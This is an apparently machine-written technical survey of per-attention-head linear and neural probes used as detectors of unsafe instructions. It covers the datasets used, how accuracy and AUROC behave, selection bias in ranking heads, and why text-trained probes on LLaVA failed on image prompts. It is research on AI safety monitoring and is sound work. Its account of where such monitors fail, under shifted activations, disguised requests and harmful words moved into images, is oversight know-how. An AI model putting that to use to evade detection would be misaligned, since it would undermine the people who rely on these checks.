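# Probes on individual attention heads as classifiers of safe and unsafe instructions, and how well they transfer

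## Attention heads, probes and the measures used

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network while the network stays fixed. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In work on the safety of language models, researchers usually train the probe to separate safe instructions, which a model should follow, from unsafe ones, which it should refuse. The labels come from the dataset they use. Some researchers train one probe for every attention head. An attention head is one of many parallel units that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones, and a model with seven billion parameters can have a thousand of them.

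A probe is attractive as a monitor because it takes almost no compute and classifies a request before the model starts its reply. Probing each head separately could also show where the model represents safe and unsafe requests differently. How useful that information is depends on what the probe reads and how researchers train and score it.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same build. Each layer changes a token's vector by adding something to it:

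new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. The feed-forward part of a layer works on each token separately, and only the attention heads move information between tokens.

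For a given token, an attention head first computes a short "value" vector for each available token from that token's residual stream. It then gives these tokens weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of their value vectors. Finally, it multiplies this sum by an output matrix to produce a vector as long as the residual stream, so that the layer can add it there. Per-head probes read the weighted sum, called the head activation, before the output matrix is applied.

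The position matters because the heads' contributions are added together after the output matrix and cannot be separated again from the sum alone. Standard software does not store the head activations separately. It joins the vectors of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so cutting the joined vector into equal pieces recovers each head's activation exactly. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) captures head outputs in this way. The method also works for newer models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, because the joined vector still holds one piece per head.

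The 7B model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 heads to probe. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and each head activation has 128 (4,096 / 32). The 13B model has 40 layers of 40 heads, or 1,600 heads. Other models of similar size differ. Gemma-7B, for example, has only 28 layers of 16 heads, according to *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026).

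### Which token to read

Each attention head produces one activation per token, and most studies train the probe on the activation at the last token. Language models of this kind apply a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*). Only the activations at the last token can therefore reflect the whole instruction. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position.

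Chat models wrap an instruction in a template, with markers that close the user's turn and open the model's, so the last token is often a template marker rather than the last word of the request. In *AISA*, which describes a defence against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) tracked the output of per-head probes token by token through a prompt. On malicious prompts, the probes on different heads disagreed for much of the way, then converged sharply at the closing template tokens. They showed no comparable convergence on benign prompts. A detector can therefore use the probe outputs at the closing tokens and ignore those from the rest of the prompt.

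*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares residual-stream vectors at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. The vectors at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. At that later position, a harmful request that the model accepts is grouped with the harmless ones. A probe that reads the final template token may therefore be detecting an upcoming refusal rather than harm, and in a well-trained model the two coincide often enough to hide the difference. The comparison concerns the residual stream, and individual heads could behave differently.

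A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can also miss harmful requests. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that applying the probe to the tokens of the request itself detected some of these. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares the final token with three ways of using the whole sequence: averaging over all tokens, taking the highest average score in any 16-token window, and learning which tokens to weight. Work on attention heads has mostly used the last token.

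### Training one probe per head

Per-head probing of this kind comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper about truthfulness. It joined questions to true or false answers and recorded each head's activations at the last token of the answer. It fitted one probe per head on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. While the model wrote, the method shifted the activations of the best-scoring heads in the direction associated with true statements, and the model's answers became more truthful. The paper also reports a gap of about 40 percentage points between how often the probes identified a true answer and how often the model gave one, which suggests that a model can hold information its output does not reflect.

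Safety researchers have used the same procedure with different labels. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) applied linear probes to all 1,024 heads of Llama2-7B-chat, using harmful and harmless instructions instead of true and false answers. *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (2025) probed the heads of models that also accept images.

1. Collect instructions with labels. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for example, takes its unsafe questions from two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and BeaverTails, and its safe ones from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary factual queries.
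2. Run the model once on each instruction, without letting it write a reply, and store the last-token activation of every head. In a 7B model of the LLaMA type that means 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers per instruction.
3. Set part of the data aside. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* keeps 30% for testing; a fifth is also common.
4. Fit a separate classifier for each head on the remaining data. The usual choice is logistic regression.
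5. Score each classifier on the part set aside. The result is one number per head, which papers tend to show as a grid with layers along one side and heads along the other.

Logistic regression turns a head activation into a probability. In the form that Song and colleagues use,

p = sigmoid(w · a + b)

Here a is the head activation, w is a list of 128 weights and b is a single number. The product w · a multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts w · a + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the instruction is unsafe. When w · a + b is zero, p is 0.5, the usual threshold. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an unsafe example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. *Inference-Time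 Intervention* leaves out b. With or without b, the classifier is called a linear probe because the boundary between the two classes is flat, a hyperplane in 128 dimensions.

Some studies use a small neural network instead. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) pass each head activation through hidden layers of 128 and 32 units before the final sigmoid. Between the layers they apply the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and lets the boundary bend. For a 128-number activation, a linear probe has 129 adjustable numbers and this network has 20,673. The network can find distinctions that no flat boundary captures, but its success is weaker evidence about the model. A flexible probe can partly separate the classes by itself, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the activations already lie on two sides of a plane.

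### Accuracy, false positive rate and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. Guessing gives about 50% when there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Accuracy can mislead when the numbers are unequal, because a probe that labels every example unsafe reaches 100% on a test set that contains only harmful requests.

The false positive rate is the share of safe examples that the probe wrongly flags as unsafe. Doda's probes, which read the residual stream of three models, caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests from a test set called SorryBench. They also wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. Lowering the threshold would catch more unsafe requests but also flag more safe ones.

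AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures performance without depending on a particular threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three unsafe instructions the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%, and its false positive rate is one in three. The unsafe instruction scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an unsafe and a safe instruction, so the AUROC is 0.89.

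Accuracy can fall to chance level while AUROC stays the same. Suppose a change in the input adds the same vector d, called an activation offset, to every activation, for safe and unsafe instructions alike. A linear probe then computes w · (a + d) + b, which raises or lowers every total by the same constant, w · d. The order of the examples doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But if the constant is large enough, all the examples end up on one side of the threshold, and accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%. A linear probe can therefore have chance-level accuracy even when the activations still separate the two classes perfectly. This argument doesn't apply to a neural-network probe, because it is nonlinear and a shift can change the order of the examples.

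The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out examples from the training datasets, while cross-dataset transfer is performance on a dataset that was not used in training. When several datasets are available, researchers can use leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, in which they train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on each.

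### How an image reaches the same heads

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied example and the model whose activations Li and colleagues examined. LLaVA-1.5 scales a picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026) and produces a vector for each of the 576 patches. A connector, a small two-layer network, converts these vectors to the length of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the tokens of the written instruction, and processes all of them with the same layers and heads. If the instruction is 30 tokens long, about 95% of the tokens are visual.

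The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B is Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes. Its 7B version also has 32 layers of 32 heads. The text comes after the image, so the last token can still gather information from everything before it. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens and found that, in the middle and late layers, information about objects in a picture passes from the visual tokens to the last token. They also point out that the visual tokens don't correspond to words in the language model's vocabulary when they enter it.

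A probe trained on text can be applied unchanged to an image prompt, because the head and the length of its activation are the same. In the test by Li and colleagues, however, text-trained probes mostly did not work on image prompts.

### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in this literature. Li and colleagues describe five of them. Song and colleagues use the other two, AdvBench and HarmBench, as collections of clearly harmful prompts.

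| Dataset | Input | Labels | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text | safe | 52,000 everyday instructions with responses from an OpenAI model |
| XSTest | text | both | 250 safe instructions, often with alarming vocabulary (killing a Python process, say), and 200 unsafe ones |
| AdvBench | text | unsafe | harmful requests, stated directly |
| HarmBench | text | unsafe | harmful requests from a framework for testing whether models refuse |
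| SafeBench | text, or text with image | unsafe | 500 harmful instructions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid |
| VLGuard | text with image | both | 3,000 images, some safe and some harmful; the safe images come with both safe and unsafe questions |
| MM-SafetyBench | text with image | unsafe | 5,040 malicious pairs of text and image in 13 scenarios, with three images to each question |

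Only XSTest and VLGuard contain both safe and unsafe examples. Training on the other datasets requires taking safe examples from one source and unsafe examples from another, so the label coincides with the source. For example, AdvBench consists largely of commands, and Natural Questions consists largely of search engine queries. A probe that had only learned to distinguish commands from queries would do well on a mixture of the two, and testing it on held-out examples from the same mixture would not reveal the problem.

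### What a successful probe leaves open

If a probe is accurate, the head's activation contains information that a simple classifier can use to separate safe from unsafe instructions in the dataset tested. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ask whether that information reflects harmfulness or only wording that the harmful examples happen to share. Testing the probe on data from other sources can help answer this, as can testing it on prompts rewritten to keep the wording and change the meaning, or to change the wording and keep the meaning.

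A probe could pass all such tests and still read information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. The 40-point gap in *Inference-Time Intervention* suggests this can happen, since the probes detected a distinction that the model's own answers often did not reflect. To learn whether a model uses the information in a head, researchers have to switch the head off or add a vector to its activation, and see whether the model refuses more or less often. Some papers use the term "safety head" for heads whose probes score well and others use it for heads on which refusal depends, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that these are the same heads.

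## How accurate probes are across heads and layers

In the models where researchers have probed every attention head, probes on almost all the heads separate unsafe from safe text better than chance. Wei, Huang and colleagues probed all 1,024 heads of Llama2-7B-chat and all 1,600 of the 13B version in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They used 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 420 harmless ones from a cleaned version of Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety. They fitted a linear probe to each head on 600 of these instructions and tested it on the other 240.

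Probes on about half of the heads had an accuracy above 95%. The least accurate probe reached 78% in the 7B model and 74% in the 13B model, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on heads in the middle layers were generally more accurate than those on heads near the beginning or the end.

With only 240 test instructions, small differences on the map mean little. A head with a true accuracy of 95% will classify about 228 of the 240 correctly, give or take three or four. If every head in the 7B model had this accuracy and made its mistakes independently, chance alone would spread the scores from roughly 90% to 99%. The weakest heads score well below that range, so some heads carry less usable information than others, but the order among the strongest heads could be mostly noise.

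### Fifteen positions in each layer

Researchers can also attach probes at other points in a layer. In *AISA*, Song and colleagues compared 15 positions in every layer, covering the stages of the attention and feed-forward computations and the residual stream. They used an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned without safety data to be as helpful as possible, and prompts from AEGIS-2, a benchmark of about 33,000 human-labeled prompts.

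At most positions, the linear probes matched or beat specialised moderation models, which had scored below 82% in the benchmark's original evaluation. Accuracy varied widely from head to head. Head activations gave the lowest accuracy of all 15 positions when Song and colleagues averaged over every head, and the highest when they kept only the most accurate heads.

The low average is unsurprising because a probe on one head uses 128 numbers, while a probe on the residual stream uses 4,096. Heads have more chances to produce a high maximum, since each layer of this model has 32 heads and only one residual stream. Combining several heads also averages out some of their errors. The result is a good reason to build a detector from heads, but it is weaker evidence that heads contain information the residual stream lacks, because each head computes its activation from the residual streams of the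 tokens it attends to.

Heads kept their advantage when Song and colleagues retrained the probes on ALL-4, their own mixture of about 14,000 prompts, and across four versions of the model with different amounts of safety training. Accuracy was fairly even across the 15 positions in the versions with little safety training but varied more in the strongly safety-trained versions.

Song and colleagues also measured how much the heads' predictions converge at the closing template tokens, which fill the last five positions. They tracked the entropy of the predictions from 16 selected heads, a measure of how uncertain or scattered the predictions are. On malicious prompts, the entropy began to fluctuate at the start of these tokens and then dropped sharply. They suggest that benign prompts lack this drop because such prompts are more varied than harmful requests, which share common patterns.

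Part of the convergence may arise because the probes were fitted to activations at the last position. Activations at earlier positions can look quite different, so predictions there may be unreliable. But that would affect both kinds of prompt, so it does not explain why the convergence was much stronger on malicious prompts.

### Ranking the heads

To build a single detector, Song and colleagues rank all heads by their accuracy on a validation set, keep the best K, and average the probabilities that these heads' probes assign to "unsafe":

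q = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

With K = 16, the 16 linear probes have 129 numbers each, or 2,064 in total. They take up about 4 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, which is negligible compared with the model's eight billion parameters.

As the number of selected heads (K) grows, accuracy rises quickly to a peak and then slowly declines. The decline is slight in instruction-tuned models, so extra heads make little difference. It is steeper in uncensored models, where choosing the right heads matters more. Most of the selected heads are in the middle layers, and the selection shifts towards later layers only in strongly safety-trained models.

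Ranking heads by accuracy has a statistical cost, because the scores at the top of the list are partly luck. Suppose that none of a model's 1,024 heads carried any information about safety, and that a researcher scored each probe on 100 validation examples, half of them unsafe. Every probe would be guessing. Its expected accuracy would be 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

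or 5 percentage points. If the probes guess independently, the highest of 1,024 such scores lies, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean:

50% + 3.25 × 5% ≈ 66%

About 29 heads would score 60% or more, and the best 16 would average between 62% and 63%. On fresh data, all of them would fall to 50%.

More validation data reduces this problem. With the 240 examples used for the map by Wei and colleagues, the best uninformative head would score about 60% by luck. The worst head in that map reaches 78%, so luck cannot explain the result. With the roughly 2,800 validation examples in ALL-4, the best uninformative head would score only about 53%. Correlation between heads also reduces the effect, because heads that make similar mistakes have fewer chances of producing an extreme score than the same number of independent heads.

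To avoid overstating the accuracy of the best heads, researchers usually divide the data into three parts. They fit the probes on a training set, rank the heads on a validation set, and measure the final accuracy on a separate test set. The validation scores of the top-ranked heads tend to be too high, because those heads ranked highly partly by chance. ALL-4 has all three sets. Wei and colleagues used only two, so the highest accuracies on their map are slightly inflated. This doesn't affect their claims about the map as a whole, which didn't involve selecting particular heads.

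### Attention output and the residual stream

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, compared probes on attention output with probes on the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They probed the combined attention output of all heads in a layer, so their results don't show how accurate probes on single heads are. For each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate, they trained a linear probe in every layer on the tokens of 10 harmful prompts and 10 safe prompts from Alpaca.

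The probes were then tested on other data, with 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K as safe examples and 100 requests from HarmBench as unsafe ones. Each prompt's score was the highest of the 55 probe outputs.

| Reading site | Mean test accuracy | Mean test AUROC | Mean accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

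The one-point difference in test accuracy is too small to rank the two sites, especially as each probe uses only 20 prompts. The differences in AUROC and on other data favour attention more clearly. Probes at both sites lost much accuracy on the other data, even though mathematics problems and harmful requests have little in common. Most of the attention probes' errors were missed harmful requests. Their accuracy was high in most layers on mathematics, but only in intermediate layers on HarmBench. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the attention probes missed far more of the HarmBench requests.

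Another comparison slightly favors the residual stream, though it concerns truthfulness rather than safety. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. It averaged the outputs of probes on the best head in each layer, and compared the result with the same average for residual-stream probes. Across five models, the two sites differed by at most 0.5 AUROC points on two benchmarks, and on a third the residual stream was ahead by 1.8 to 2.3 points. Together, the two studies give no general reason to prefer attention. The better site seems to depend on the data and on how researchers combine the probes.

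### How much the heads overlap

Guo and colleagues also tested how much the choice of head matters. For three models, they picked one head per layer in different ways and averaged the probes' probabilities over all layers. Their probes read the same head activations as the safety probes, at the last token of the prompt, but harm and truth may be spread differently across heads, so their results may not apply to safety probes.

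Using a random head in each layer came within 0.7 AUROC points of using the best head in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Using the five best heads per layer instead of one changed AUROC by at most 0.1 points. Even using the worst head in every layer lowered AUROC by only 0.5 to 3.7 points.

Most heads in a layer repeat information that a few others already provide. The probabilities from different heads in the same layer had an average correlation between 0.65 and 0.75. Guo and colleagues also calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many independent predictions would contain as much variety as the actual ones. It was 5.7 for the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-2-7B and 3.7 for the 32 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

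This seems to conflict with *AISA*, where the choice of heads made a large difference. Averaging probably explains some of the discrepancy. In the truthfulness study, too, the AUROC of heads within a layer had a typical spread of 5% to 7% of its mean, but little of that spread remained once Guo and colleagues averaged over about 30 layers. A detector built from only a few heads averages over less, so it depends more on which heads it uses.

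Their results for layers are similar. Averaging over all layers beat the single layer that did best on the training data in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark that they tested, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUROC points. The best layer also changed with the training data used to choose it. For Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark, five overlapping portions of the training data each gave a different best layer. A researcher who ran the selection only once could have reported one of them as the place where the model represents truth.

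### The depth at which accuracy peaks

Studies of safety probes disagree about which layers best separate safe from unsafe prompts, partly because they use different methods. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) maps this by head without training a probe. It estimates how much the distributions of harmful and benign prompts overlap in each head, with low overlap meaning clear separation. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trains one linear probe per layer on the residual stream, using 3,600 prompts from a version of the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench that includes attacks. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and places its probes where it finds the distinction easiest to read with a linear classifier.

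| Study | What it reads | Where separation is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single heads | middle layers |
| Song and colleagues | single heads | mostly middle layers; later in strongly safety-trained models |
| *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* | single heads | layers 4–9 in Llama-3, layers 6–11 in Llama-2 |
| Shah and colleagues | attention output of a layer | layers 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24, on other data |
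| *NeuroBreak* | residual stream | later layers (93%, against 76% in shallow ones) |
| *Prompted to Discriminate* | one token position in a late layer | about two thirds of the way through the model |

"Middle layers" covers a wide range here. In a 32-layer model, layers 4 to 9 are in the first third, while layer 21 is about two thirds of the way through.

The structure of a transformer could account for some of the spread. Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays available until a later layer cancels it, so the accuracy of probes on the residual stream can keep rising with depth, as it does in *NeuroBreak*. A head's activation contains only what that head gathers in its own layer. Heads near the end may gather information that helps predict the next word but has little to do with harm, which would make probes on them less accurate even while the residual stream still separates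 safe and unsafe instructions well.

The studies agree more about the first few layers, where probes are usually least accurate. These layers have done little to combine words into the meaning of a request, so a probe there has to rely largely on individual words. Even so, probes on the weakest heads in Llama2-7B-chat were at least 78% accurate on AdvBench and Alpaca, which suggests that individual words are often enough to tell safe from unsafe instructions in this data.

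### From accurate heads to a location

Wei and colleagues found that probes on half of the heads could distinguish safe from unsafe instructions almost perfectly. They took this as a sign that the task is easy for a head, rather than as a map of where the model keeps its knowledge of safety. They argued that finding the parts that matter for safety requires looking at smaller units, such as individual weights.

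A signal shared across heads would produce such a map. Each head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. If some early component has already separated safe from unsafe instructions in the residual stream, many of these matrices will preserve part of the separation, even if their heads serve some unrelated purpose. Hundreds of probes would then succeed because of that one component. To test this, one could reduce the residual stream to 128 numbers with random matrices and train probes on the result. If these probes did as well as those on real heads, one could infer little about any particular head from its probe's accuracy.

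Existing evidence is consistent with a widely shared signal. Song and colleagues found useful information at nearly all of their 15 positions, and the truthfulness study found correlated heads. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes averaged about 87%, compared with 90% before. So even within a single layer, the distinction can be read along more than one direction, and a probe's weights show only one of them.

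The signal also seems to persist through large changes in a model's safety training. Song and colleagues trained probes on four versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard one, an uncensored one, one with extra safety training and one that its developer had fine-tuned on illicit material. They compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Many similarities exceeded 0.265, which is rare for two random vectors of 128 numbers. They concluded that the models acquire a "safety awareness" in pretraining, before any safety training. As further support, they note that even the uncensored version refused, or gave only slightly helpful answers to, more than 45% of the harmful prompts they tried.

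But random vectors are a weak baseline for this comparison. The four versions descend from the same base model, and Song and colleagues trained the probes on the same prompts, so the probes' weights would probably have been similar even if they had picked up wording that the unsafe prompts share. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the representation intact, but it doesn't show whether that representation is about safety.

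Easy data could also explain much of the accuracy. The *AISA* detector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 99% on a test set that mixes jailbreak prompts with ordinary instructions, but 79% on one that mixes forbidden questions with benign prompts that look harmful. The heads and probes were the same for both sets, and both sets come from collections that contributed to the detector's training. The choice of prompts made a 20-point difference, about as large as the gap between the best and worst heads in Llama2-7B-chat. The pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca resembles the easier set, and a classifier that only counted words might do well on it.

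A stricter criterion selects fewer heads than the half that score above 95%. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* looks for heads that separate harmful from benign prompts and whose distributions stay stable when an attacker disguises the request. Only 80 of the 416 heads it analyses in Llama-3 and 43 of 480 in Llama-2 meet both conditions. This criterion still describes what the activations contain, not how the model uses them.

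Wei and colleagues removed between 10 and 300 of the most accurate heads from the 7B model to see whether those heads mattered for refusal. For comparison, they removed individual weights that were important for refusing harmful requests but unimportant for general ability. When the model kept the same level of general ability, removing the weights consistently made it answer more harmful requests than removing the heads did. They concluded that the most predictive heads are not necessarily the only ones responsible for safe responses.

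Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, measured how well each layer of several models separates jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They similarly treat a high score as a sign that the layer is useful for detection, not as evidence that it causes the jailbreak. They then took a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed, and skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of benign prompts, so these layers contribute to harmful answers, at least in this model. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, and the information the classifier used may be only a small part of that.

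## The test that moved probes from text to images

In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li and colleagues found that most of their text-trained probes for LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed accurate on a second text dataset but failed on prompts with images.

The result could mean that the heads stop representing harm when a picture is present, but a simple shift in the activations or the choice of test prompts could also produce similar numbers.

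### The experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Li and colleagues assembled three datasets. TextSet A contains everyday instructions from Alpaca and prompts from XSTest. TextSet B also takes its safe examples from Alpaca, but its unsafe ones come from SafeBench. MultiSet contains written instructions with images, and one of its two parts uses SafeBench requests.

The researchers randomly split TextSet A into training and validation sets in a 4:1 ratio. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they trained a small neural network on the head's activations for ten epochs, or passes through the training set, and measured its accuracy on the validation set. They then tested the same networks on TextSet B and MultiSet without further training. Afterwards, they swapped the text sets, training on part of TextSet B and testing on TextSet A.

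On TextSet B, the probes on about 85% of the heads, or roughly 870, were more than 80% accurate. Some were slightly less accurate than on TextSet A, but Li and colleagues considered the drop negligible given the differences between the datasets. On MultiSet, the accuracy of nearly all the probes fell to the level of random guessing. Swapping the text sets gave similar results.

The paper also plots activations with t-SNE, a method designed to show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The plots show the output of six whole layers, from layer 0 to layer 24, rather than single heads. Safe and unsafe samples become easier to tell apart in deeper layers and are already clearly distinct at layer 9, so Li and colleagues suggest that safety might be a fairly simple or "shallow" concept.

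They also found that activations for prompts with images differ markedly from those for text alone. A t-SNE plot can show that the activations differ but is a poor guide to how they differ, because t-SNE does not preserve distances. Separate clusters for text and image prompts could mean that the image shifted all activations equally, or that it also mixed together the activations for safe and unsafe prompts.

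Li and colleagues concluded that the safety alignment of LLaVA's language model, its training to refuse harmful requests, is not robust to the difference between text and image inputs. They then made the model's answers safer with a method that corrects its activations during generation.

Their conclusion is about alignment, but the probes tested only whether a classifier can tell safe from unsafe instructions using the activations. Even without images, a model can answer unsafe prompts that a probe could identify as unsafe. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave the same text prompts to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. LLaVA answered 26.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and Vicuna 9.5%. Some of LLaVA's training data was harmful, but removing the samples a classifier had flagged lowered LLaVA's figure only to 22.5%.

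So LLaVA's weak refusal comes partly from its training on images and text, and it persists even when the prompt has no image. The probes still separated safe from unsafe text well in this weakened model. If accurate probes and weak refusal can occur together on text, the probes' failure on images doesn't explain why LLaVA answers harmful image prompts.

### Problems with the datasets and the probes

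Both text sets include safe examples from Alpaca, so the move from TextSet A to TextSet B is only partly a test on new data. A probe could pass it by learning what Alpaca instructions look like and labelling everything else unsafe. It would misclassify the safe prompts in XSTest but classify all of TextSet B correctly. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that most probes flag harmful requests from a new source, but much weaker evidence that they accept safe ones.

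The swapped version of the experiment is harder in this respect, because probes trained on Alpaca and SafeBench must classify XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. The results were similar, which is evidence that the probes don't only recognise Alpaca. However, the overall accuracy could still hide many errors on these safe prompts. It is also unclear how many of them there are, because the paper's table and text give different numbers of safe and unsafe XSTest prompts.

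The choice of probe adds another uncertainty. Li and colleagues used neural networks with about 20,000 parameters each, rather than linear probes, while a 4:1 split leaves only about 160 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts for training. Many different settings of those parameters would fit so few examples equally well. They may give the same results on other text but different results on unfamiliar inputs, such as activations from image prompts. A linear probe has far fewer parameters, which leaves less room for such differences. Running linear probes on the same data would have helped to show how much of the failure came from the activations and how much from the networks.

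SafeBench requests appear in both TextSet B and MultiSet. In the swapped experiment, the probes were therefore trained on SafeBench requests as text and then tested on them with images. They still failed, so unfamiliar topics are unlikely to be the main reason.

But the written instructions may have changed too. In an example elsewhere in the paper, an image shows the heading "Steps to manufacture illegal drugs" above three empty numbered items. The written instruction is to fill in the list with about 100 words per item, and it never mentions drugs. If the SafeBench prompts in MultiSet have this form, the harmful words have moved into the picture and the remaining text is harmless. A text-trained probe might then fail because it correctly classifies the written instruction as safe. To isolate the effect of the picture, researchers would have to keep the original written request and attach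 an irrelevant image.

### What a shift does to accuracy

A more basic problem is that the paper describes both parts of MultiSet as unsafe, and it is unclear what "random guessing" means on a test set without safe examples.

Suppose a linear probe gives each prompt a score and labels it unsafe if the score is above 0. On text, the scores are normally distributed around −2 for safe prompts and +2 for unsafe prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe labels about 97.7% of each group correctly.

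Now suppose that adding an image raises every score by 4. The safe prompts are now centred at +2 and the unsafe ones at +6. The probe still flags practically all unsafe prompts, but only 2.3% of the safe ones fall below the threshold. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is

(2.3% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 51%

The AUROC does not change. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe score has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, with or without the shift. The unsafe score is therefore higher with probability

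Φ(4 / √2) ≈ 0.998

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe still ranks the prompts almost perfectly, and moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would bring its accuracy back to 98%.

The table gives the accuracy for other shifts, on a balanced test set and on one that contains only unsafe prompts.

| Shift of every score | Accuracy, half safe and half unsafe | Accuracy, unsafe only |
|---|---|---|
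| +4 | 51% | 100% |
| +2 | 75% | 100% |
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| −1 | 92% | 84% |
| −2 | 75% | 50% |
| −3 | 58% | 16% |
| −4 | 51% | 2% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in every row on the balanced set. On the unsafe-only set, AUROC is undefined because there are no safe prompts, and accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe labels unsafe. That share can take almost any value, depending on the shift.

If MultiSet contains only unsafe prompts, it is therefore hard to explain a map with nearly every head close to 50%. An image would probably shift each head's scores by a different amount. Suppose these shifts are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 16, or four times the distance between the two classes. On a balanced test set, about 84% of the heads would then have an accuracy below 55%, much like the map Li and colleagues describe. On an unsafe-only set, about half of the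 heads would score above 95%, about two fifths would score below 5%, and very few would be near 50%.

A large shift therefore fits the reported result well if MultiSet also contained safe prompts. If all the prompts were harmful, a large shift fits badly, and something else must have made the probes accept about half of them. For example, the probes might have flagged one part of MultiSet and accepted the other, which would give 50% if the parts were the same size.

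A shift can account for the failure of nearly all heads only if it is several times larger than the difference between safe and unsafe prompts. If the shift had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 16, about a fifth of the heads would keep a balanced accuracy of 92% or more, and the map would show some 200 working heads. These figures are for linear probes. In the networks that Li and colleagues used, a shift could also change the order of the scores.

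### Four explanations for the failure

The failure on MultiSet has at least four possible explanations. When a prompt includes an image, the difference between safe and unsafe prompts may be absent from the activations. It may be present but shifted, or it may lie along a direction that text-trained probes do not measure. Finally, the test set may be misleading, and the probes may work better on image prompts than the result suggests.

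These explanations make different predictions for a well-designed test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe image prompts:

| Explanation | AUROC of text-trained probes | Subtracting the average shift | New probes trained on image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | about 0.5 | does not help | fail |
| Displaced | high | restores accuracy | succeed, with similar weights |
| Another direction | about 0.5 | does not help | succeed, with different weights |
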